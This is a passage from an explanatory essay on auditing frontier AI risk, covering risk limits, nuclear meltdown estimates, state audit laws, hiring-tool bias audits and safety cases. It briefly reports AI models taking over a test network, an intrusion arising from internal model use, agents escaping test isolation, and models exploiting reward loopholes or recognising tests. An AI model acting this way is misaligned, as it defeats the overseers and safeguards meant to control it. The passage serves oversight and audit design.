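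The main advantage of a risk limit is that it applies directly to the harm. It also lets a regulator hold different dangers to the same standard. If a company sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, they could allow very different numbers of deaths without anyone noticing. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The company can still look for the cheapest safeguards that work.

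But the company still has to produce the estimate, and it has a strong incentive to make it low. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the path to a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different assessors about each. That would make it harder for one person to skew the overall estimate.

Borrowing a limit from another industry helps a standard-setter only a little. The yearly chance that regulators accept of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Even with an agreed limit, somebody would still have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Nuclear engineers tried this in the 1970s.

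### How nuclear engineers estimated a meltdown

By 1975, American commercial reactors of the main types had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting their fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, said the risks therefore had to be "estimated, rather than measured". The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

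The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to its possible causes.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail to start. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. A pipe then bursts without emergency cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. These figures are invented, but the team had real data on pumps, pipes, valves and operators' mistakes. With those data it could estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if nobody had ever seen it fail.

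The probabilities of the important sequences added up to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

Critics disputed the figures, and in 1977 the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They said the factor of five was too small but could not say what should replace it. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought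 Rasmussen agreed.

One reason was that failures often share a cause. In the pump example, a fire could disable both pumps at once. If only a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that also stop the other pump, both fail about once in 1,000 attempts, roughly ten times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Another reason was that some of the study's probability distributions came from just a few observations. The team also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty, even though a single automatic safety feature, which many reactors lacked, cut the calculated probability of one type of meltdown tenfold. Other errors made the estimated risk too high. For example, the study left out the chance that operators would improvise their way out of trouble.

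Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown support only the claim that the meltdown rate is below one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, so most of the confidence in it had to come from the calculation.

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the true rate was one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was about 7%. The accident makes a wider range of error more plausible, though one accident can't prove the estimate wrong.

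The study did better at ranking dangers. It found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed significantly to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator had not changed its priorities to match. A small coolant leak and human error both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island.

### From an estimate to a limit

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards pressed for numerical safety goals. The commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the committee's 1980 trial proposal, which set an upper limit, above which a plant was unacceptable, and a lower goal. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, the upper limit was ten delayed cancer deaths and the goal was fewer than two. The committee estimated that pollution from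 a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity would kill between 10 and 200 people.

A plant that met these limits might still have to become safer if the improvement was cheap enough. The committee suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and $5 million for each early death. It also gave somewhat more weight to a rare accident with many victims than to many accidents with one or two victims each.

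The regulator's final policy, in 1986, compared nuclear risk with the risks people already faced. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, nor should the risk of fatal cancer from the plant exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The 1975 study put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at one in 1,600, so the limit for prompt deaths would be about one in 1.6 million. The regulator uses these goals mainly to judge whether new general requirements are worth imposing, and does not need to prove that each plant meets them exactly.

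### What carries over to AI

AI researchers can copy the practice of breaking a disaster into steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine types of cyber attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Most of the work came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Each of its models has the same basic form:

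expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine cyber security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers also had language models act as experts to get more estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges, which produced a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

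In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of the time. AI increased the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they did, and no single factor dominated. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain, especially when they considered more capable AI. That is worrying because the method relies on them for most of its numbers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since the study.

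Above all, AI lacks data on how often components fail. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a valve sticks. The nearest equivalent in AI is how often a model completes one step of an attack in a test, and somebody then has to guess how much that would help a real criminal. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts that early AI estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement, and points out that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement successfully.

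But expert judgement is more reliable for some risks than for others. Lewis and colleagues thought it could be reliable when the experts had long experience of the system, as in horse racing, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over many races. Experts on ransomware have seen a great many attacks, but nobody has seen a successful biological attack that depended on AI, so a numerical estimate of that risk deserves much less trust.

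AI also has shared causes of failure, perhaps more than reactors do. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on the rest. If a developer uses one model to answer questions and a near-copy to check the answers, multiplying their failure rates would wrongly treat the failures as independent, as with the two pumps. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also adapt, looking for another way in when one is closed.

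### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids most of these estimates. The developer names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and states which safeguards the model needs once it has that ability. An auditor can repeat the tests and inspect the safeguards. Two auditors are much more likely to agree about a test score than about the yearly probability of a catastrophe, so the criterion is more reliable in the accountants' sense.

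A pass mark based on a model's abilities is less relevant to the harm than one based on risk. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they reduce it enough. Considering abilities one at a time can also hide how they combine. A model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and writing deceptive emails might be more useful to a criminal than one that excels at only one of these.

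Koessler and colleagues point out that the pass mark may also be too strict. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to a disaster rather than how likely that was. A frightening ability may add little risk if few people want to misuse it or society has good defences.

The scoring rule can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 40. It scores 60% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures, so with a threshold of 50%, the scoring rule decides the result. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule, but another company could choose the less cautious one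 and describe it as a technical detail.

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of pass mark. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, use that to choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. This seems best for auditing too, provided the company shows how it derived the capability thresholds from its risk limit.

### The added-risk example

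For dangers that existed before AI, it makes sense to ask how much a model adds. Suppose that people make ten attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI:

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successes a year, or one a century

A new model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4:

10 × 0.001 × 1.4 = 0.014 successes a year

The model therefore adds 0.004 successes a year. If the limit on added risk is 0.01, it passes.

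Now suppose the evidence shows only that the multiplier lies between 0.8 and 2.6, a range much like the one from the biology trial. The addition could then be anywhere from −0.002 to 0.016, and the model would fail at the upper end. A negative figure would mean that the model hinders attackers, perhaps by giving them bad advice.

So a standard has to specify which estimate governs.

| Rule | Figure | Result |
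|---|---|---|
| The central estimate must be below 0.01 | 0.004 | Pass |
| The top of the range must be below 0.01 | 0.016 | Fail |
| The chance of exceeding 0.01 must be below 5% | Roughly 12% | Fail |

The last row assumes that the range is a 95% interval, with values near the middle more likely than those at the ends.

"Central estimate" can mean either the median or the average. The reactor study reported medians, which some readers mistook for averages. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of five of the median, the average is typically about 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 20, the average is typically more than five times the median. A developer could therefore pass on the median and fail on the average with the same evidence.

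A rule that uses only the central estimate gives a developer no reason to improve poor evidence, because a wild guess and a careful measurement count the same. Under a rule that uses the top of the range, hardly any model would pass, however safe it was, if the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 100. A compromise would be to adapt the nuclear industry's paired limits. The developer fails if the central estimate is above the limit and passes if the whole range is below it. In between, the developer has to add safeguards or collect better evidence before a full release.

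The model in the example falls in between. If its developer adds safeguards that remove half of the help it gives, the upper multiplier drops from 2.6 to 1.8, the largest addition becomes 0.008, and the model passes. A capability threshold alone could not have shown that halving the help was enough.

The same calculation can produce a capability threshold. The added risk reaches the limit when the multiplier is 2, so experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that multiplier, and the developer would set the threshold somewhat below that score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, describes how to link test scores to risk in this way. The auditor can then check the score with some confidence and report separately on how well the evidence supports the link.

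### Added to what?

The limit should apply to the number of extra successes, because percentages can mislead. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Likewise, a multiplier of 1.4 adds 0.004 successes a year if there are ten attempts, but 0.04 if there are 100. The model could also encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from 10 to 15, there would be 0.021 successes a year, 0.011 more than without the model, which is over the limit even on the central estimate.

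Deciding what to compare the model with is harder. A company could choose a world without AI, a world with its own earlier models, or a world with everything its competitors have released. Suppose each new model raises the chance of success by 40% over the one before. The first three add 0.004, 0.0056 and 0.0078 successes a year, and all of them pass, although together they add more than 0.017.

If the standard compared every model with the world before the first one, the third would fail. The developer could reasonably object that criminals already have the second model, so blocking the third would prevent less harm than estimated. But if every company counts its rivals' models as part of the background, each can justify a risky release by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting models that rivals are expected to release would be even worse, since each company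 could be reckless because it expected the others to be. A fixed starting date is the safer choice for a pass mark. The developer can still report how its model compares with its rivals' models, so a regulator can take that into account.

### The lines in use in 2026

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, though developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers must also explain why they consider the risk acceptable and include a safety margin. The Code sets no numbers, so two companies could set very different tiers and both comply.

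The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber security if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026, as a precaution, and classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September.

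Two competent auditors could disagree about how to apply these definitions. For example, Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but no security staff were watching, so the network may not count as "reasonably hardened". A list of required defences would settle the matter, though OpenAI would have to update it as defences improved.

Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. These statements could both be true, since a model might help experts a lot without enabling novel weapons. But an outsider who saw only the verdict would not know how close the model came to the threshold.

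Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, linked particular capabilities to particular safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on risk reports.

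The argument for the change is reasonable. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may not become much safer, and the company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But this again treats rivals as part of the background, and every other developer can make the same argument. The change also makes the policy harder to audit. Under the old promise, an auditor who found a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards could say that the company had to pause. Now the auditor would also need to know how far ahead the company was and what counts as a significant lead.

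### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable?

Engineers can use their expertise to estimate a risk, but not to determine how much of it other people should bear. The reactor study left that judgement to "a broader segment of society", but Lewis and colleagues found that people had used the study to judge acceptability anyway. The committee that drafted the 1980 goals regarded choosing limits as mainly a social and political task.

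Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on AI risk, and describe three ways to choose a level. A regulator can base the limit on risks people already accept, such as those of driving. But drivers choose to drive and get the benefit, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI. A regulator can also copy another industry, although limits in other industries vary enormously. Or it can weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators have done this by using company revenue to measure benefit, but that would work badly for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company that made it.

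For now, developers make most of these decisions. California's SB 53 defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic but sets no limit on its probability. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but Martino Lena objects that developers still have wide discretion over what counts as adequate justification for their criteria.

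A company that sets its own pass mark can always pass, because it can choose a lenient threshold or raise a strict one when a valuable model is about to cross it. Developers can reply that they understand their models best, and that a threshold fixed in law might be out of date within months. Those are good reasons to let them propose tests and safeguards, which depend on technical knowledge, but not to let them decide how many deaths are acceptable.

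Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set safety standards either, and proposes a public list of the points where developers make value judgements, such as how to count refusals. Developers would have to explain their choice at each point, so that regulators could compare companies and spot outliers. This would make a lenient pass mark easier to see, but wouldn't stop a company from using it.

A better division of labour would give each decision to the people best placed to make it. In the added-risk example, the government would set the limit of 0.01, the starting date for comparisons and the rule for which estimate to use. The developer would propose the test score and the safeguards, and publish the reasoning that connects them to the limit. The auditor would check that reasoning and whether the developer set its threshold before seeing the results.

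Few governments have set such a limit, so an auditor will usually have to use the company's own. The audit report should state separately whether the company stayed within its limit and how that limit compares with those of other developers. If the company changed its limit during the past year, the report should give the old limit, the new one and the test results the company had when it made the change.

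## Can an audit judge a company's procedures or arguments instead?

An auditor who can't measure a harm and has no agreed limit to apply can still check whether the company works carefully and whether its reasons for calling a model safe are sound. An audit of procedures compares what staff did with what a standard, a law or the company's own policy requires. An audit of a safety case examines a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both give the auditor something to inspect today, but a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, and a persuasive argument can be wrong.

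### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard from December 2023, requires a company to decide which of its activities the certificate will cover, name the people responsible, assess the risks, and choose measures to control them. The company must justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An outside certification body then inspects records and interviews staff.

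Suppose a company's procedure says that a senior manager must approve a risk assessment before each release. The auditor picks ten releases from the past year and asks for the signed assessments. If two are dated after the release, the company has broken its own rule. Any competent auditor would reach the same conclusion, so the criterion is very reliable. But the standard doesn't limit the risk itself, such as how often a model may help a hacker. The company decides how much risk its managers may accept, so all ten assessments could be in order even if one accepts a risk that most people would reject.

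Readers should also check what a company claims about the standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to safety risks as "informed by" ISO 42001 and other standards, a claim an auditor could hardly prove false. An ISO 42001 certificate is easier to check because it names the activities it covers, though these may not include training the company's most powerful models.

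### Scoring a process instead of passing it

A certificate gives a yes or no, so it can't show whether a company barely meets a requirement or does much more. A maturity scale grades each practice instead. For example, a scale for keeping test environments off the internet might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody is responsible for it |
| 1 | The company has a written rule |
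| 2 | Records show that staff follow the rule |
| 3 | Staff regularly try to break the isolation and repair what they find |
| 4 | Outsiders also try, and the company publishes the results |

The levels are ranks, not amounts of safety, and averaging them can hide a serious weakness. A company that scores 4 out of 4 on nine practices and 0 on isolation averages 3.6, but its agents could still escape onto the internet. A standard should therefore set a minimum level for each important practice.

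*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version for AI systems in general. It includes a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects, a maturity matrix and a report template. The matrix grades both the process and the results of each stage, because either alone would give an incomplete assessment. The researchers tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewed six experts, and found early signs that it was usable and could identify problems specific to each system.

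Two trials by the method's designers can't show that systems with high scores do less harm, and Kim and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They rely on the widely accepted premise that how people design and govern a system affects how it behaves, and say that proving this would take long studies across many fields. The premise is plausible, but an auditor should not convert a high maturity score into a lower probability of catastrophe.

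### Auditors inside the company

Most large listed companies and banks already have an internal audit department, which examines how the organisation manages its risks. It reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests three levels at which such a department could work in a frontier AI company. The ratings in the table come from that paper and are based on reasoning about each type of audit rather than on measurements.

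| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly a finding goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; filters that block harmful answers | Quickly, as people find new ways round the safeguards | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection against theft of the model | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

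Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they don't stop a thief from copying it. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance that developers complied with their own safety frameworks, the published policies on how they handle severe risks. Outside evaluators tested particular models, and security certificates covered information security. Neither covered, for example, the use of powerful models inside the company before release. The Hugging Face intrusion began with such use seven months later.

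An internal auditor could have kept asking who received the warning signs that OpenAI missed. External auditors usually come for a few weeks. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so auditors visiting once a year would see about one in three while it was new. Gomez and colleagues discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits as alternatives, although more frequent audits take more of the safety teams' time.

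Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries, so their opinion can't replace an independent one. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in external specialists and decides who may see the most sensitive information. An outside auditor could then recheck a sample of the internal team's work and rely on the rest if the sample is sound. The EU's Code of Practice allows this, since it requires developers to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them choose who does the work.

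Good records can also hide a bad culture. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. Robinson wrote that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. Auditors have no good unit for culture, but they can look for evidence of it by asking when a safety concern last delayed a release, how long managers took to answer it, and what happened to the career of the person who raised it.

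### What auditors must verify in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

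From 1 January 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased models, response to incidents, and risks from using models internally. An auditor then has to check several things each year:

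- The framework exists and covers the ten subjects.
- The company did what the framework promised.
- The company published a report for each new or substantially modified model, with a summary of its risk assessments.
- The company sent the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months.
- The company made no materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance.

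The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and their causes, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. This means the auditor mainly judges whether the company kept the commitments it wrote for itself. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good or whether the model is safe.

In an invented example, Company A writes in its safety framework, "We assess cyber risks before major releases and apply appropriate safeguards." Company B writes, "Before every release, we run 300 attack tasks with safeguards on, and we do not release if the model completes more than three." Company A complies by testing for one afternoon and adding a filter. Company B runs 290 tasks, the model completes none, and the company releases it. Company B has to explain why it deviated from its framework, even though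 it knows far more about its model than Company A does.

A company can therefore easily comply with a vague framework. The penalties make vagueness more attractive, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies of this size ($1 million is 0.2% of the minimum revenue), but a lawyer might still advise the company to remove the number 300.

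Some parts of the law counteract this. The company must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so it can't skip the subject. In the detailed assessment of controls, an auditor can write that Company A has no procedure for deciding what counts as "appropriate". The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days, so customers can compare the two frameworks. If it weakens its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An auditor should check which version was in force when the company made each decision. Otherwise, a company could pass by lowering its standard shortly before the audit.

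Redactions could weaken the comparison. A company may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, and the law lets it send the state a redacted copy as well. The auditor sees the unredacted material, but the officials who might bring a case could have a report with its most important pages blacked out.

During debate on the Illinois bill, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms were capable of doing the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply doesn't answer TechNet's objection, since even an excellent auditor can't say whether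 a safeguard is "appropriate" if nobody has defined the word. But the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the law mostly requires auditors to check whether a company did what it said. They need a national standard mainly to judge whether the company promised enough.

The law requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but few such standards exist. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the only generally recognised framework for AI risk management is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

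California considered a similar system first. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* proposed yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California and New York both dropped the audit requirement from their final laws.

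### An exact metric, and 18 reports

A precise criterion can still leave problems, as New York City found with hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results.

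The main metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose that a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and recommends 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is:

0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants fairly well on average and still reject many Black women.

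Two auditors with the same data will get the same ratio, which can't be said of most measures of frontier AI risk. But the law sets no minimum ratio. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, yet an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

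Very few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and the rest can decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision. An employer whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before choosing can argue that the law doesn't apply. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

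The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the right office.

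Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers, so a giant developer can't easily exempt itself. But a company that applies its framework only to "major" releases has the same freedom as the New York employers to decide what is covered. If a law lets the company define "major", the auditor should list every model the company released and check the reason for each exclusion.

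### Broad duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the opposite weakness. Its audits are compulsory for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so scope is rarely in doubt, but many of the Act's duties are very broad. Each year a platform must assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children, then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

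Suppose a video platform finds that its recommendations lead some teenagers to material about extreme dieting, and responds by showing a warning. To judge whether the warning worked, the auditor needs a way to measure how much less of the material teenagers watched afterwards and a standard for how large a drop is enough, but the law provides neither.

The first reports came out in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor had to give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. When auditors had to write their own criteria, some relied on the platform's definition of terms the law left open. This has the same drawback as ICAEW's remedy for vague rules. A company that defines "effective" as "the warning appeared on every relevant video" will probably pass.

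Auditors also qualified their opinions, and some withheld an opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This left readers without an audit opinion on duties where the regulator had already seen signs of trouble. The auditors' caution is understandable, because a firm that declared a platform compliant would be embarrassed if the Commission fined the platform a month later.

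The audits were still useful. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has to publish a response explaining what it will change or why it won't. Procedural faults, such as a complaint form that users can't find, are easy to describe and repair. An auditor can separate the duties that have a settled benchmark from those whose benchmark was written by the audit firm or the platform, so that readers don't take good marks on forms and deadlines as a verdict on the risks to teenagers.

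### How a safety case works

Checking a company's procedures shows whether it did its work, but not why that work should make the model safe. A safety case is an argument that tries to explain why. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

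A safety case has four main ingredients:

- A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this model cannot write working attack code".
- Evidence is what supports the claim, such as the records of 300 failed attempts.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it might say that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers tried hard to help the model succeed.
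- A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

Defeaters can apply to different parts of the case. If a criminal has already used the model to write attack code, the claim is false. If the test server recorded its own crashes as failures by the model, the evidence is bad. If the model failed alone but could succeed with a skilled person correcting its mistakes, the evidence is accurate but doesn't support the claim. In a good safety case, the writers list the defeaters they have thought of and answer each one, or admit that they can't.

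### A small case about cyber attacks

Suppose a developer wants to release a small model for customer service and claims that it cannot materially aid a serious cyber attack. The claim needs definitions before anyone can test it. Say that a serious attack is one that causes more than $100 million in damage or shuts down a hospital, and that material aid means cutting the time a skilled attacker needs by more than 10%. The developer might then argue for the claim in five steps.

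| Step | Evidence | A possible defeater | What an auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model can aid an attack in four ways: finding flaws, writing attack code, moving through a network and deceiving staff | A study of past attacks | Attackers may use AI in a new way | Whether the study supports the list | Whether the list is complete |
| 2. The model fails tests of all four abilities | 300 runs for each, with no successes | The marking program missed some successes | The logs, the marking and a repeat of the tests | Little, for these tasks |
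| 3. The testers brought out the model's full ability | Extra training and better tools made no difference | A specialist team could do better | How hard the testers tried, and whether the auditor's own team does better | Whether anyone else could succeed |
| 4. People also get no material help from the model | A trial with 40 security professionals | Real attackers may work differently | How the developer ran the trial | Whether the result applies to criminals |
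| 5. The model will remain this weak after release | Limits on tools; protection against theft | A customer may connect it to more powerful software | The settings and the security | What people will build later |

The auditor can verify most of step 2 but only part of the other steps. Even in step 2, 300 runs without a success support only the claim that the success rate is below about 1%.

Step 4 shows how a defeater can change the result. Suppose 20 professionals with the model finish an attack exercise in an average of 9.5 hours, and 20 without it take 10 hours. The model appears to save 5% of the time, which is below the 10% limit. But if individual times typically vary by about three hours, the 95% interval runs from a saving of 24% to a loss of 14%, so the trial hasn't ruled out material aid. The developer shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof that the model stays below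 the limit. It could run a larger trial, add safeguards or make a weaker claim.

Long arguments also accumulate doubt. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that every step holds is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

An argument with five steps isn't very convincing overall if each step is only fairly convincing. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reader would need to be about 99% sure of each step. The 41% chance that the argument fails isn't the chance that the model is dangerous, because a claim can be true even if an argument for it fails.

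Developers can't use this argument for the strongest models. It fails at step 2 for GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's test network in every completed run. Gomez and colleagues note that arguments based on inability have justified much of the industry's focus on testing models, and that this approach reaches its limits as models cross higher capability thresholds. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop an attacker from using the ability. Its evidence would include the hours experts needed to get past the safeguards and the share of planted misuse that its monitors caught. A new jailbreak could suddenly defeat that argument, so the developer can honestly claim only something like "an attacker with this much skill and time will probably not get much help before we stop them".

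An auditor can examine such a case the same way as the simpler one, and should search for defeaters the developer left out. The auditor can then report which evidence is sound, which defeaters remain unresolved, and which steps rest on judgement.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for results, often while using software tools. The July intrusion happened before any public release, so a safety case written just before launch would come too late to prevent that sort of accident.

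OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It said that the documentation would ideally meet that standard, but it didn't propose making full safety cases compulsory at once. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several that an auditor could turn into criteria:

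- Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set a level that blocks further training.
- They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit.
- They should attack their own test environments, using versions of the model from the training run.
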